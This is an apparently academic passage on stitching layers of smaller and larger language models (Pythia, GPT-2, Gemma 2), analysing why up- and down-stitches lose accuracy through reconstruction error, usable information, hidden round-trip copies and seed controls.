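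The result shows that the up map loses almost nothing that the small model's upper blocks need. So when an up-stitch does badly, the likely reason is that the small model's state either lacks information the large model's upper blocks need or holds it in a form they can't use.

The large → small → large round trip bounds how much of the up-stitch's excess loss can come from the small model's narrower width. Both the round trip and the up-stitch give the large model's upper blocks a vector from the same affine subspace, the one the up map can reach. The round trip's excess loss was 0.15 nats for Pythia, 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for Gemma 2, compared with 0.85, 0.31 and 0.92 for the up-stitch. Being restricted to the subspace can therefore account for at most about 18% of the up-stitch's excess loss for Pythia, 13% for GPT-2 and 33% for Gemma 2. The rest depends on which vector in the subspace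 the small model's state is mapped to.

For Gemma 2, the round trip itself causes a noticeable loss, perhaps because the cut is later and the large model uses more of its width there. The bound also applies only to these maps, since another up map would reach a different subspace.

### Round trips measured in variance

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) reports a round trip between Qwen3 models, scored on the states themselves. The paper is mainly about steering reasoning models towards shorter answers, using a direction built on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. To find out how much of a larger model's state the small model's tools could handle, Vitenko fitted affine maps between the 1.7B model and two larger ones, 8B and 30B-A3B. The 30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parameters on each token.

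All the states come from about 70% of the way up each model. Vitenko fitted the two maps for each pair of models separately, by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), so unlike Chen and colleagues' maps, they were not trained to invert each other. Vitenko tested the maps on 10,000 held-out states from web and chat text, all scaled to unit length before scoring.

| Route to the larger model's state | 8B | 30B-A3B |
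|---|---|---|
| Larger model's own state, mapped into the 1.7B space and back | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| 1.7B model's state, affine map | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| 1.7B model's state, affine map plus a small neural network | 0.465 | 0.512 |

The figures are fractions of variance explained. The round trips lose 42% of the variance for the 8B model and 31% for the 30B-A3B. The 1.7B model is 2,048 wide, and the usual widths given for the other two are 4,096 for the 8B and 2,048 for the 30B-A3B. If those are right, width would explain none of the 30B-A3B's loss, because it is as wide as the 1.7B model and a suitable pair of maps could return every one of its states exactly.

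A better explanation is what the down map was trained to do. Its job is to predict the 1.7B model's state, so it has no reason to keep the parts of the larger state that are useless for this. The equal-width version of the worked example behaves the same way. The down map drops y₃, and no up map can bring it back, even though there is a spare coordinate that could have carried it. A second, smaller loss comes from the up map, which learned to shrink y₂ because of q. Together they leave an error of 1.16, or 0.917 of the variance explained. (Vitenko also rescaled the intermediate vector to a standard length, which may have cost a little more.)

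In the same example, predicting the large state from the small model's own state explains 0.871, less than the round trip's 0.917. Vitenko's results have the same ordering with wider gaps, 0.437 against 0.584 and 0.500 against 0.686. Both routes end with the same kind of up map, but the round trip starts from the larger model's state, so its vector in the 1.7B space still carries some of what the larger model computed and has none of the smaller model's quirks.

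Adding a neural network with 4,096 hidden units to the affine map raises the explained variance by only 0.028 and 0.012. Vitenko doesn't treat the network's score as an upper bound, but the small gains suggest that most of what an affine map fails to predict isn't encoded in the 1.7B state in a simple nonlinear form.

### Retrieval in both directions

Another way to score a map is to check whether it sends a state to the right neighbourhood. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) does this for 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its method, MATCHA, predicts each target layer from a weighted mixture of all the source layers, followed by a linear projection and a small neural network. MATCHA is much more flexible than an affine stitch, and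 it uses only the state of the last token in each prompt.

They trained on about 1,000 prompts and tested on 300 others. Recall@1 is the share of test prompts for which the true target state is the nearest one to the mapped state. Precision@1 is the share for which the right mapped state is the nearest one to the true target state. Jaccard@5 takes each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after mapping and divides the size of the overlap by the size of the union. The token version does the same after converting states into next-token predictions with the target's unembedding.

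The table also includes Command-V, an earlier method that fits a linear regression between layers at the same relative depth and is therefore closer to a stitch.

| Measure | MATCHA, deeper → shallower | MATCHA, shallower → deeper | Command-V, deeper → shallower | Command-V, shallower → deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 0.847 | 0.808 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Precision@1 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.465 |
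| Jaccard@5 | 0.433 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.325 |
| Token Jaccard@5 | 0.422 | 0.449 | 0.294 | 0.281 |

The two directions give similar results, and neither is better on every measure. With MATCHA, mapping to the shallower model is better on Recall@1 and Jaccard@5 but worse on the other two measures.

Sudakov and colleagues call these groups "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger", but they sort the models by number of layers. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so a map from the 3B to the 7B counts as bigger to smaller. By the widths they list, only 11 of the 18 pairs in that group run from a wider model to a narrower one. Six run from narrower to wider, and one has equal widths. Averaging over the group therefore partly hides any effect of width.

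The lowest validation errors for individual pairs are more informative because they can be compared by parameter count within a family. These errors are mean squared errors on normalised states.

| Pair | Smaller → larger | Larger → smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 0.174 | 0.114 |
| Llama 1B and 8B | 0.145 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3B and 8B | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B | 0.037 | 0.033 |
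| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | 0.065 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | 0.061 | 0.036 |

Predicting the larger model's states is harder in five of the six pairs, sometimes by nearly a factor of two. The exception involves Llama 3B, which is hard to predict from every source. The error in predicting it from the other six models ranges from 0.155 to 0.190, compared with 0.033 to 0.039 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The choice of target affects the error far more than whether the source is larger or smaller, as in the BERT experiment. Part of the difference between targets may be an artefact of the normalisation, which uses a single mean and standard deviation for all the entries in a layer and so depends on how a model's values are distributed.

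Retrieval is too coarse a test to show most of this. A mapped state only has to be closer to the right target than to 299 wrong ones, and the states of different prompts are usually far apart, so a map can lose much of the target's variance and still pass.

### Similar geometry, different loss

The stitched models could have quite different losses even if the reconstruction errors were equal in both directions. Suppose the large state is (c, u) and the small state is (c, q), where the shared part c has variance 9 and the private parts u and q are independent with variance 1. The best affine map in either direction leaves an error of 1 out of a total variance of 10. The canonical correlations and all other scores based on these covariances are also the same in both directions.

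Now suppose that the next token is one of two equally common words, and the sign of u determines which. The large model's upper blocks use u to predict the word almost perfectly, so its loss is near 0. The small model has no access to u, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The up-stitch can't supply u, so its loss is 0.69 nats higher than that of its target, the large model. The down-stitch can't supply q, but the small model's upper blocks don't use q, so its loss equals that of its target, the small model. Both stitches therefore have the same loss as the small model.

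A general formula describes what the example does by hand. Let e be the error in the state at the cut. For small errors, the KL divergence between the intact target's predictions and the stitched model's is approximately

½ e F eᵀ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the target's predictions change when the state moves in each direction. Averaged over tokens, and treating F as roughly constant, this is ½ tr(F Σ_e), where Σ_e is the average of eᵀe. The reconstruction error is tr(Σ_e), which amounts to assuming that every direction matters equally. Two stitches with the same reconstruction error can therefore differ in loss by a large factor, depending on whether their errors fall in directions that the target's upper blocks use.

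Robin Chan and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure for linear classifiers. If one encoder maps closely onto another, then a classifier built on the first can imitate any classifier built on the second. Their outputs differ by at most a constant times the mapping error times the size of the imitated classifier's weights. The asymmetry can come from these weights, because large weights on a low-variance direction turn a small mapping error into a large change in predictions. The bound covers only a single linear layer followed by a softmax, and a stack of transformer blocks can amplify errors further.

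Their measurements suggest that the geometric similarity of two encoders is only loosely related to how similarly they behave. On a film-review sentiment task, the similarity of two encoders under CCA had a linear correlation of 0.93 with the similarity of their classifiers' predictions, against 0.23 for linear CKA. But the rank correlations on the same task were below 0.2 for every measure, including the directional one. A few very dissimilar encoders probably produce the high linear correlation, and among the rest, geometric similarity is a poor predictor of which pairs will behave alike.

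## Why mapping up loses: what the smaller model has not computed

Chen and colleagues attribute the limit on up-stitching to the smaller model. This makes sense because the larger model's upper blocks can only use what they receive from the smaller model's lower blocks. The explanation fits the GPT-2 up-stitch, but the Pythia and Gemma 2 up-stitches do much worse than their small models, so these two pairs must lose something more.

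The small model's state could lack information in two ways. It might not determine some fact about the text, or it might determine the fact in a form that the larger model's upper blocks can't use.

### What a state contains and what a model can use

A theorem called the data-processing inequality says that processing data can't add information to it. If w is the next token, x is the small model's state and t is any function, then

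I(w; t(x)) ≤ I(w; x)

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about w from knowing the state. The up map is one such function, so its output can't contain more information about the next token than x does. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply the inequality to stitching. Suppose the target's upper layers make the best possible predictions from the target's own state, and the stitch can be any function. They prove that a perfect stitch then exists exactly when the source's state has all the information about the answer that the target's state has.

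The small model's state almost certainly has at least as much information about the next token as the large model's, so missing information probably doesn't explain the up-stitch's loss. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer language model almost surely gives different final-token states to different texts. The proof treats the difference between the states for two texts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different states rules out the first case. In the second case, random initialisation has zero probability of landing in the set, and gradient descent can't concentrate the distribution of possible weights onto it.

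They also looked for collisions in trained models, including the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families. Among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, no two had the same final-token state at any layer. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from the states at a given layer. For each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose state matches. On GPT-2 small, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error.

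The small model's state and the large model's state at a given token both determine the whole text up to that token, so they have exactly the same mutual information with the next token. This measure gives no reason to expect the up-stitch to lose anything. Almudévar and Ortega attribute the asymmetry between a network's earlier and later layers to the information that non-invertible layers discard, but that explanation doesn't carry over to language models reading text.

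Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. SIPIT has to rerun the model for every candidate token, which an affine map can't do. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and in effect counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse function in practice.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on who is reading. Their example is an encrypted message, which has just as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. To define usable information, choose a set V of functions that turn a state into a probability for each possible next token:

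H_V(w | x) = the lowest average of −ln f(x)[w] over all functions f in V

I_V(x → w) = H_V(w) − H_V(w | x)

Here f(x)[w] is the probability that f gives to the true next token, and H_V(w) is the lowest loss that a function in V can reach without seeing the state. Usable information can increase with processing, as it does when someone decrypts a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Xu and colleagues show that, for linear predictors with Gaussian errors, usable information is the fraction of variance explained times the total variance.

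For an up-stitch, V contains every affine map followed by the large model's fixed upper blocks. H_V(w | x), the capacity ceiling, is then the lowest loss that any up-stitch at this cut can reach. Adding a second affine map wouldn't lower this loss, because two affine maps in a row are equivalent to a single affine map, which V already includes. Adding a transformer block before the map could lower it, because the block is nonlinear. The data-processing inequality therefore holds for usable information as long as the processing is affine. The up map can only rearrange results that the small model's lower blocks have already computed.

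### Computation that neither half performs

Suppose a text has two independent yes-or-no properties, coded as s₁ and s₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The product s₁s₂, which is +1 when the properties agree and −1 when they differ, determines which of two words is the next token. A state that holds s₁ and s₂ in separate coordinates therefore fully determines the next token.

The product of the two properties has zero correlation with either one, so the best affine prediction of it is always 0. If the large model's upper blocks read the product from one coordinate and turn it into a probability with a logistic function, no affine map can bring the loss below ln 2 (0.69 nats), the loss from guessing. A small MLP layer could easily compute the product.

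The up-stitch's loss then depends on where each model does this computation. In every row of the table, the small model's lower blocks have computed s₁ and s₂ but not the product.

| Small model computes the product | Large model computes the product | Small model's loss | Large model's loss | Best up-stitch's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut | Above the cut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above the cut | Below the cut | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
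| Never | Below the cut | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Never | Above the cut | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row the up-stitch is worse than both of its parents, even though the map is the best possible. The small model computes the product in its upper blocks and the large model in its lower blocks, but the stitched model runs neither set of blocks. This could explain part of the Pythia and Gemma 2 results even if the maps were fitted correctly. The Pythia stitch, for instance, leaves the small model halfway through its six blocks and enters the large one a third of the way through its twelve, and the two models may not have finished the same tasks by those points.

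The third row shows the limit that Chen and colleagues describe. The small model never computes the product, so the up-stitch has the same loss as the small model. In the fourth row, the large model's upper blocks compute what the small model cannot, and the up-stitch has a lower loss than the small model.

All four cases probably occur in a real up-stitch, on different tokens. GPT-2's near tie could therefore be a real limit or a mixture of gains and losses that happen to cancel, and we can't tell which from the average loss.

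Results from image networks fit this account. Bansal and colleagues took networks trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and stitched their lower layers into the upper layers of the 10,000-image network. All the sources did about equally well when the cut came after the first few layers, but those trained on fewer images did much worse when it came in the middle layers. The first layers seem to compute much the same things in all the networks, and a weak source only becomes a handicap once its target needs results that take more training to learn.

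### Can an up-stitch beat the small model?

The small model reads x through its own upper blocks, while the up-stitch reads x through an affine map and the large model's upper blocks. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the predictive family V can only lower the best loss or leave it unchanged. So if the large model's upper blocks, with a suitable map, could imitate the small model's, the best up-stitch would be at least as good as the small model. Such imitation may or may not be possible, so the small model's loss is not a guaranteed upper or lower bound on the up-stitch's loss.

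The stitched model can beat the small model only if the large model's upper blocks compute something useful that the small model's don't, and if the small model's state supplies the inputs in a form they can use. More upper blocks and factual knowledge stored in their weights both help with the first condition. The second depends on how similar the two models' states are at the cut.

*Patchscopes* (2024) provides some evidence that both conditions can hold. Its method inspects a model's state by inserting it into another prompt and reading the text that follows. One experiment gave Vicuna models the names of 200 well-known and 200 obscure entities, took the state of each name's last token, and inserted it into a prompt that asked for a description. The researchers scored the descriptions by their overlap with Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter model generally gave better descriptions from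 the 7-billion-parameter model's states than the smaller model did from its own. For Pythia, moving states to a larger model helped less because the smaller Pythia was already better at this task than the larger one.

The Vicuna result is weaker evidence than a successful up-stitch would be, because only one token's state came from the small model and the large model ran all of its own layers on the rest of the prompt. The result does show that a larger model can get more out of a small model's state than the small model can.

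In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined the lower layers of DINOv2, trained on images alone, to the upper layers of SigLIP 2, trained on images with text. They trained the stitch without labels to match SigLIP 2's final features, then fitted a linear classifier to the result. At some cuts, this classifier did better than one built on either original model. With the cut after only two of the 24 layers, it reached 51.4% accuracy on their classification task, between DINOv2's 46.7% and SigLIP 2's 53.5%. To check whether the extra stitch layer explained the gains, they also stitched each model to itself with the same kind of layer. After further training on the task, the mixed models did better than these controls.

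The two image models had learned from different data with different objectives, so each probably had useful features that the other lacked. They also had the same depth, and the stitch was a small neural network, which can compute functions that an affine map can't. The models in each of Chen and colleagues' pairs come from the same family, so there is less reason to expect a stitched model to beat both of them, but beating only the smaller one is easier.

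*KLAS* (2026), a method for choosing where to cut models for stitching, includes the most direct recent experiment on language models. It joined the lower layers of Llama 3.2 1B to the upper layers of Llama 3.2 3B, trained the results further, and scored their answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A stitched model with 1.4 billion parameters got a ROUGE-1 score (overlap of words with reference answers) of 0.593, and one with 2.6 billion, which used more of the large model, got 0.645. The comparison doesn't include the 1B model alone, so it doesn't show whether either stitched model beat it. The further training could also have taught the stitched models to do the missing computation.

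### Splitting the up-stitch's excess loss

Almudévar and Ortega also show that, for a fixed set of upper layers and a permitted family of stitches, the lowest excess loss over the target equals the usable information that the target's state has beyond the source's. They count the excess as zero if the stitched model beats the target. The result follows from the definitions, so it applies to language models even though their experiments covered only image networks. Chen and colleagues' maps may not be the best possible, so the excess losses of their up-stitches are upper bounds on this information.

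Subtracting the excess loss of the large model's round trip leaves the excess loss due to starting from the small model's state. Chen and colleagues don't make this split, so the figures below are differences between their published losses, in nats.

| | Pythia | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-stitch's excess loss over the large model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Lost when the large model's own state makes the round trip | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
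| Remainder | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Small model's loss minus large model's loss | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Remainder minus the gap between the models | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.46 |

The remainder is the larger part in every pair, and the last two rows show whether the small model's weaker predictions can account for it. They can for GPT-2, where the remainder is slightly smaller than the difference in loss between the two intact models. The negative number this leaves could mean that the large model's upper blocks make up for a little of what the small model lacks, but it is calculated from four rounded losses and could be as close to zero as −0.01. The difference between the intact models is about two thirds of the remainder for Pythia and only about a quarter for Gemma 2. This leaves 0.24 and 0.46 nats, which are too large to come from rounding and need another explanation.

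One possible cause of the loss is computation that neither half does. Another is mapping error, where a better affine map exists but training on reconstruction error didn't find it. Even a small mapping error can matter. Mai and colleagues trained some of their stitches to match the target's state at the cut, as Chen and colleagues did, and got errors there of only about a thousandth. The errors in the final features were much larger, especially for early cuts, and Mai and colleagues suspect that the frozen layers amplified the mismatch.

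Losses don't simply add when the upper blocks are nonlinear. If the narrower space and the small model's state make each other's damage worse, the subtraction counts all of the extra damage in the remainder. The split is therefore only a rough guide to which part is bigger.

### Information hidden in the round trip

The round-trip figures may also be too optimistic because of how Chen and colleagues trained the maps. They penalized errors in recovering the large model's state from the down map's output using the up map. The down map could reduce these errors by storing the large model's information in directions that the small model barely uses.

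The same thing happens in a better-known system. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu and Zhmoginov (2017) trained an image translator on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, with a penalty for failing to recover the original image after translating it there and back. The network avoided the penalty by putting details of the photograph into the map as a faint high-frequency pattern that people could hardly see. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that an aerial photograph contains far more information than a simplified map, so the map has to store the surplus somewhere. The same could be true of a large model's state and a small model's state.

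A small calculation shows why the stitching objective encourages this. Let u be a coordinate of the large state with variance 1 and no counterpart in the small model, and let q be a coordinate of the small state with variance 0.01 and no counterpart in the large model. Take α = 1 and count plain squared errors. If the maps ignore both coordinates, the error is 0.01 for the down map and 1 for the up map, and the two round trips add 1 and 0.01, for a total of 2.02.

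If the down map instead writes 0.316u where q belongs, and the up map multiplies that coordinate by 3.16 to recover u, both round trips become exact. The down map's error rises to 0.11, because 0.316u has a variance of 0.1. The up map's error rises to 1.1, because it now amplifies q into noise with a variance of 0.1. The total still falls from 2.02 to 1.21, so training favours the hidden copy.

The large model's state now passes through the small model's space without loss, although the small model represents nothing like u. The up-stitch does not improve, because the small model's own state has only q in that position, and the amplified q makes the up-stitch's input slightly worse.

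Chen and colleagues' work on sparse autoencoders allows an indirect check for hidden copies. Moving the small model's autoencoder to the large model adds a step in the middle of the ordinary round trip. That step reproduces the kinds of states the small model normally has, so it should remove information hidden in unusual directions. The table gives the increase in next-token loss, in nats, for each part and for the whole.

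| Pair | Round trip alone | Autoencoder alone, in the small model | Round trip with the autoencoder in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For Pythia and GPT-2, the combination is far worse than the sum of its parts, which is what we would expect if the round trip depended on hidden copies. For Gemma 2, it is close to the sum. But there are other explanations. The Pythia autoencoder describes each state with only 16 active features and the GPT-2 one with 32, compared with about 77 for Gemma 2, and sparser descriptions may work less well for states from another model. The up map may also magnify the autoencoder's errors.

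If the maps do hide information, the figures of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.30 nats understate how much of the large model's state the small model does not represent, and the remainders are too high by the same amount. The figures would still be valid upper limits on the loss caused by the narrower width, because any hidden information must also fit into the small model's 768 numbers (for GPT-2).

A cleaner test would take the down-mapped state, remove the directions in which the small model's own states vary least, and map the result back up to the large model. If the large model's loss rose sharply while the same removal hardly affected the small model, the information was hidden in those directions.

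## Why mapping down still loses

A down-stitch starts with the lower blocks of the larger, better model, yet its loss is higher than the small model's by 0.61 nats for Pythia, 0.28 for GPT-2 and 0.21 for Gemma 2. This is puzzling because the larger model's lower blocks are wider and more numerous, and they only have to replace the small model's lower blocks.

However, the larger model's state may not be further along at the cut. Chen and colleagues cut the larger and smaller models at 33% and 50% of their depth for Pythia, 42% and 50% for GPT-2, and 79% and 77% for Gemma 2. The excess loss shrinks with this mismatch, but three pairs that also differ in other ways can't establish a trend. Some of the Pythia loss may come from computation that the smaller model does before the cut and the larger model does after it.

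### The small model's space has enough room

The small → large → small round trip uses the same down map and the same upper blocks as the down-stitch, and it raises the small model's loss by at most 0.02 nats. The down map can therefore produce states that work almost as well in those blocks as the small model's own.

The round trip and the down-stitch differ only in the input to the down map. The round trip uses up(x), the small model's own state after the up map, while the down-stitch uses y, the larger model's real state. The down-stitch's loss is higher than the round trip's by 0.59 nats for Pythia, 0.28 for GPT-2 and 0.20 for Gemma 2, which is nearly all of its excess loss.

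A line of algebra shows where the error comes from:

down(y) − x = [down(up(x)) − x] + (y − up(x)) P↓

The bracket is the round trip's error, which does almost no harm. The other term is the down matrix applied to the part of the larger state that the up map fails to predict. An ideal down matrix would map this part to zero. Any remainder reaches the small model's upper blocks as error.

The round-trip penalty could make this worse by rewarding hidden copies of the larger state. But Chen and colleagues found that the penalty improved the stitches, so it probably isn't a major cause.

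### What the larger state leaves out

The small model's state contains things that the larger model has no reason to represent, like the quirk q in the earlier worked example. Suppose Pythia 70M only half recognises a name. Its state then holds a partial guess, and its upper blocks learned to work with such guesses. Pythia 160M may recognise the name properly, but it doesn't need to represent the weaker model's guess.

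That guess can still be computed from the larger state, which almost certainly determines the whole text so far. But an affine map can recover the guess only if the larger state encodes it linearly.

Sudakov and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps exist, because even their more flexible maps left errors when predicting a smaller model's state from a larger model's. The small model's upper blocks may ignore the missing parts, though.

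### How much an error costs

The same error can raise one model's loss much more than another's. Chen and colleagues' sparse autoencoders give a rough measure of this. Replacing the small model's state at the same cut with the autoencoder's approximation introduces an error of known size, and Chen and colleagues report how much the loss rises.

The table's last column scales the autoencoder's error up or down until the loss it adds would match the down-stitch's excess loss. This assumes that the added loss is proportional to unexplained variance, which is reasonable only for small errors that point in a similar mix of directions.

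| Small model | Variance the autoencoder leaves unexplained | Rise in loss | Down-stitch's excess loss | Unexplained variance with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

GPT-2 small is about three times as tolerant of these errors as the other two models. If the maps' errors behave like the autoencoders', Gemma 2 has the smallest excess because its down map is accurate, and GPT-2's down map is the least accurate of the three despite its modest excess. Chen and colleagues don't report the unexplained variance of their maps, so the last column is a prediction that someone with the maps could check. If the figure for Pythia were much lower than 0.29, that would mean the map's errors fall in directions the upper blocks are unusually sensitive to.

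Errors can also grow from block to block, as Mai and colleagues suspected in their image models. But the number of remaining blocks doesn't explain the differences between these pairs, since Pythia 70M has the largest excess with only three blocks left after the cut, while the other two small models have six. Measuring the gap between the stitched and intact small models after every block would test directly whether errors grow this way.

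### The imitation limit

The down map is trained to reproduce the small model's states. If it did this perfectly, the stitched model would be identical to the small model and have the same loss, so it would gain nothing from what the larger model does better. *BridgeKV* (Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems in which one model reads a prompt and another writes the answer. Some of these systems translate the first model's key-value cache (the stored vectors that later tokens look up through attention) into the cache that the second model would have built itself. *BridgeKV* argues that this preserves the second model's behaviour but does not aim to improve it. It instead trains a small model's translated cache towards the larger model's predictions, and the small model's answers improve.

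This limit explains why a down-stitch doesn't beat the small model, but not why it does worse. The excess loss has to come from imperfect imitation.

Imperfect imitation can even help. Suppose a coordinate s, equal to +1 or −1, determines which of two equally likely words comes next. The larger state holds s exactly, while the small state holds s + n, where n is random noise with variance 1. If the small model's upper blocks use that noisy value optimally, the small model's loss is about 0.36 nats.

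The best affine prediction of s + n from the larger state is s, because nothing in the larger state predicts the noise. The map explains only half of the small state's variance, but the small model's upper blocks now receive a clean signal, and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss stays above 0 because those blocks were trained on a noisy signal, so their predictions are less confident than the clean signal warrants.

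An imitating map can pass on some of the larger model's advantage, but only by cleaning up something the small model already represents. The map drops any coordinate that has no counterpart in the small state. All three down-stitches have a higher loss than their small models, so any such gains are smaller than the damage from mapping errors.

Training on next-token prediction removes the limit, and Tedeschini did this for his stitches between model families. His maps could produce states unlike the target's, and when he plotted the mapped states beside the target's natural states for the same tokens, the two sets formed separate clusters. The stitched models still did much worse than their targets, so imitation is not the only obstacle there.

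### Do models of similar size have more similar states?

If the similarity of models' internal states depended strongly on scale, the size gap itself would be a plausible cause of the down-stitch's loss. Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, found some evidence of such a dependence. They gave language models prompts about the Kennedy family tree, recorded the state at the end of a person's name, and compared these states across models with CKA. Models of similar scale tended to have more similar states, and states also tended to be more similar in the early and middle layers. They also joined models of different sizes from the OPT and Pythia families, using linear stitches trained on next-token prediction, and the stitched models performed only slightly worse than the originals.

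The evidence comes from a narrow set of prompts, and there are exceptions. Brown and colleagues compared Pythia models on general text and found that the 2.8-billion-parameter model's intermediate layers were unusually dissimilar to those of every other Pythia model with at least a billion parameters. The 1-billion and 1.4-billion models were more similar to the 6.9-billion model than the 2.8-billion model was, although the 2.8-billion model is closer to it in size. They point out that some of the 2.8-billion model's design choices don't follow the family's general scaling pattern.

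CKA can also be misleadingly high. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured values of 0.97 to 0.999 between versions of the same model, but warns that they are weak evidence of identity because uncorrected CKA is biased upward when there are far fewer texts than dimensions. He had 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions. A comparison based on the names in one family tree could be biased in the same way. Brown and colleagues used a corrected estimator.

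### Stitching models of the same size

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of size is to stitch two models that differ only in their random seed, using the same cut and training recipe. Neither model is richer than the other, but each has its own quirks, so the stitch's excess loss over the target would measure how much loss independent training alone adds.

Stitching image networks adds little error. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Wherever they made the cut, the stitched network's error was close to the originals'. They trained their stitches on the classification task itself, and picking one of ten classes is much easier than predicting the next token.

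*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) comes closer to Chen and colleagues' experiment. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, and from the second block onward it did worse than predicting the average state. McCann then fitted a single rotation between each pair of models, which is more restricted than an affine stitch because it can't stretch or drop any direction. After the rotation, the autoencoder explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance.

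This suggests that the models arrange their states very similarly, but it doesn't show that each token gets the right state. In his summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann reports that random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states scored 0.94 to 0.98. States with the right overall statistics can therefore score well even if they belong to the wrong tokens. A stitched model's loss would reveal such errors, but McCann's results are about autoencoders and steering.

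McCann also compared an early and a final checkpoint from one training run, which differ in how well they predict but not in size. At the layer he tested, the final model's autoencoder explained 0.907 of the variance in its own states. Across checkpoints, the score was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. If this result holds up, a gap in training can make two models hard to align even when they have the same width and depth. McCann calls it the most doubtful part of the work because it rests on one layer of one model at one pair of checkpoints.

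Laubrock did join language models of equal size in both directions. For both the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, he combined the lower layers of the base model with the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, and the reverse. The two versions of each model began from the same pretrained weights, so they still shared a coordinate system, and he passed the state across unchanged, with no learned map.

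On 40 texts, the stitched models had perplexities of 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2, which are gaps of 0.11 and 0.14 nats between the best and worst. These gaps don't measure excess loss over a target, but they suggest that exchanging lower layers adds little loss when the two models already share a coordinate system. They are weak evidence about independently trained models, which don't share one.

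Laubrock's stitches also show that a small spread in average loss can hide a large difference between directions. He asked the models whether German textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI, and scored how well their answers separated the two (0 is chance, and negative scores mean the answers pointed the wrong way). The base version of Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Eight base layers below the fine-tuned ones scored 0.59, while eight fine-tuned layers below the base ones scored −0.50, worse than either original. On factual statements, where fine-tuning had changed little, the stitched models stayed close to the originals. Laubrock cautions that the authorship scores were near chance, where small disturbances can reorder the texts.

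None of these studies measures the loss of one Pythia 70M stitched to another, but the models needed to do so are public. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) lists the checkpoints saved throughout training and the sizes, which include the 70M and 160M models that Chen and colleagues stitched.

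The control would fit Chen and colleagues' maps between two 70M seeds, with both models cut before block 3, and compare the excess loss with the 0.61 nats for the down-stitch from 160M. If the excess were about the same, independent training would be enough to explain the down-stitch's loss. If it were close to zero, the cause would have to be a difference between the 70M and 160M models, such as their size or how far each has processed the input by the cut. Repeating the test with several source seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance. The suite contains only Pythia models, so the GPT-2 and Gemma 2 down-stitches would still need separate controls.

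## How the cut layer and the training objective change the gap

Chen and colleagues report one cut layer and one training objective for each pair of models. Both choices affect the asymmetry, because the cut layer determines how much of each model runs and the objective determines which errors the map learns to avoid.

### What an ideal stitch would do at each depth

Suppose the cut comes at the very top, after the last block. The source then runs in full, and the target contributes only its unembedding. Write U_A and U_B for the unembedding matrices of the smaller and larger models, and assume a shared vocabulary of n tokens. The up-stitch's scores for the next token are

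(x P↑ + b↑) U_B = x (P↑ U_B) + b↑ U_B

The matrix P↑U_B is d_A × n, the same shape as U_A. Pretraining already optimized U_A over matrices of this shape to predict as well as possible from x, so the up-stitch can outperform the small model only through the constant b↑U_B or on text that differs from the pretraining data. By the same argument, a down-stitch cut at the top can't do much better than the large model, but it may outperform the small one.

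When the cut is at the very bottom, the source supplies only its embedding table and the target runs all of its own blocks, so the target's computation limits the stitched model's performance.

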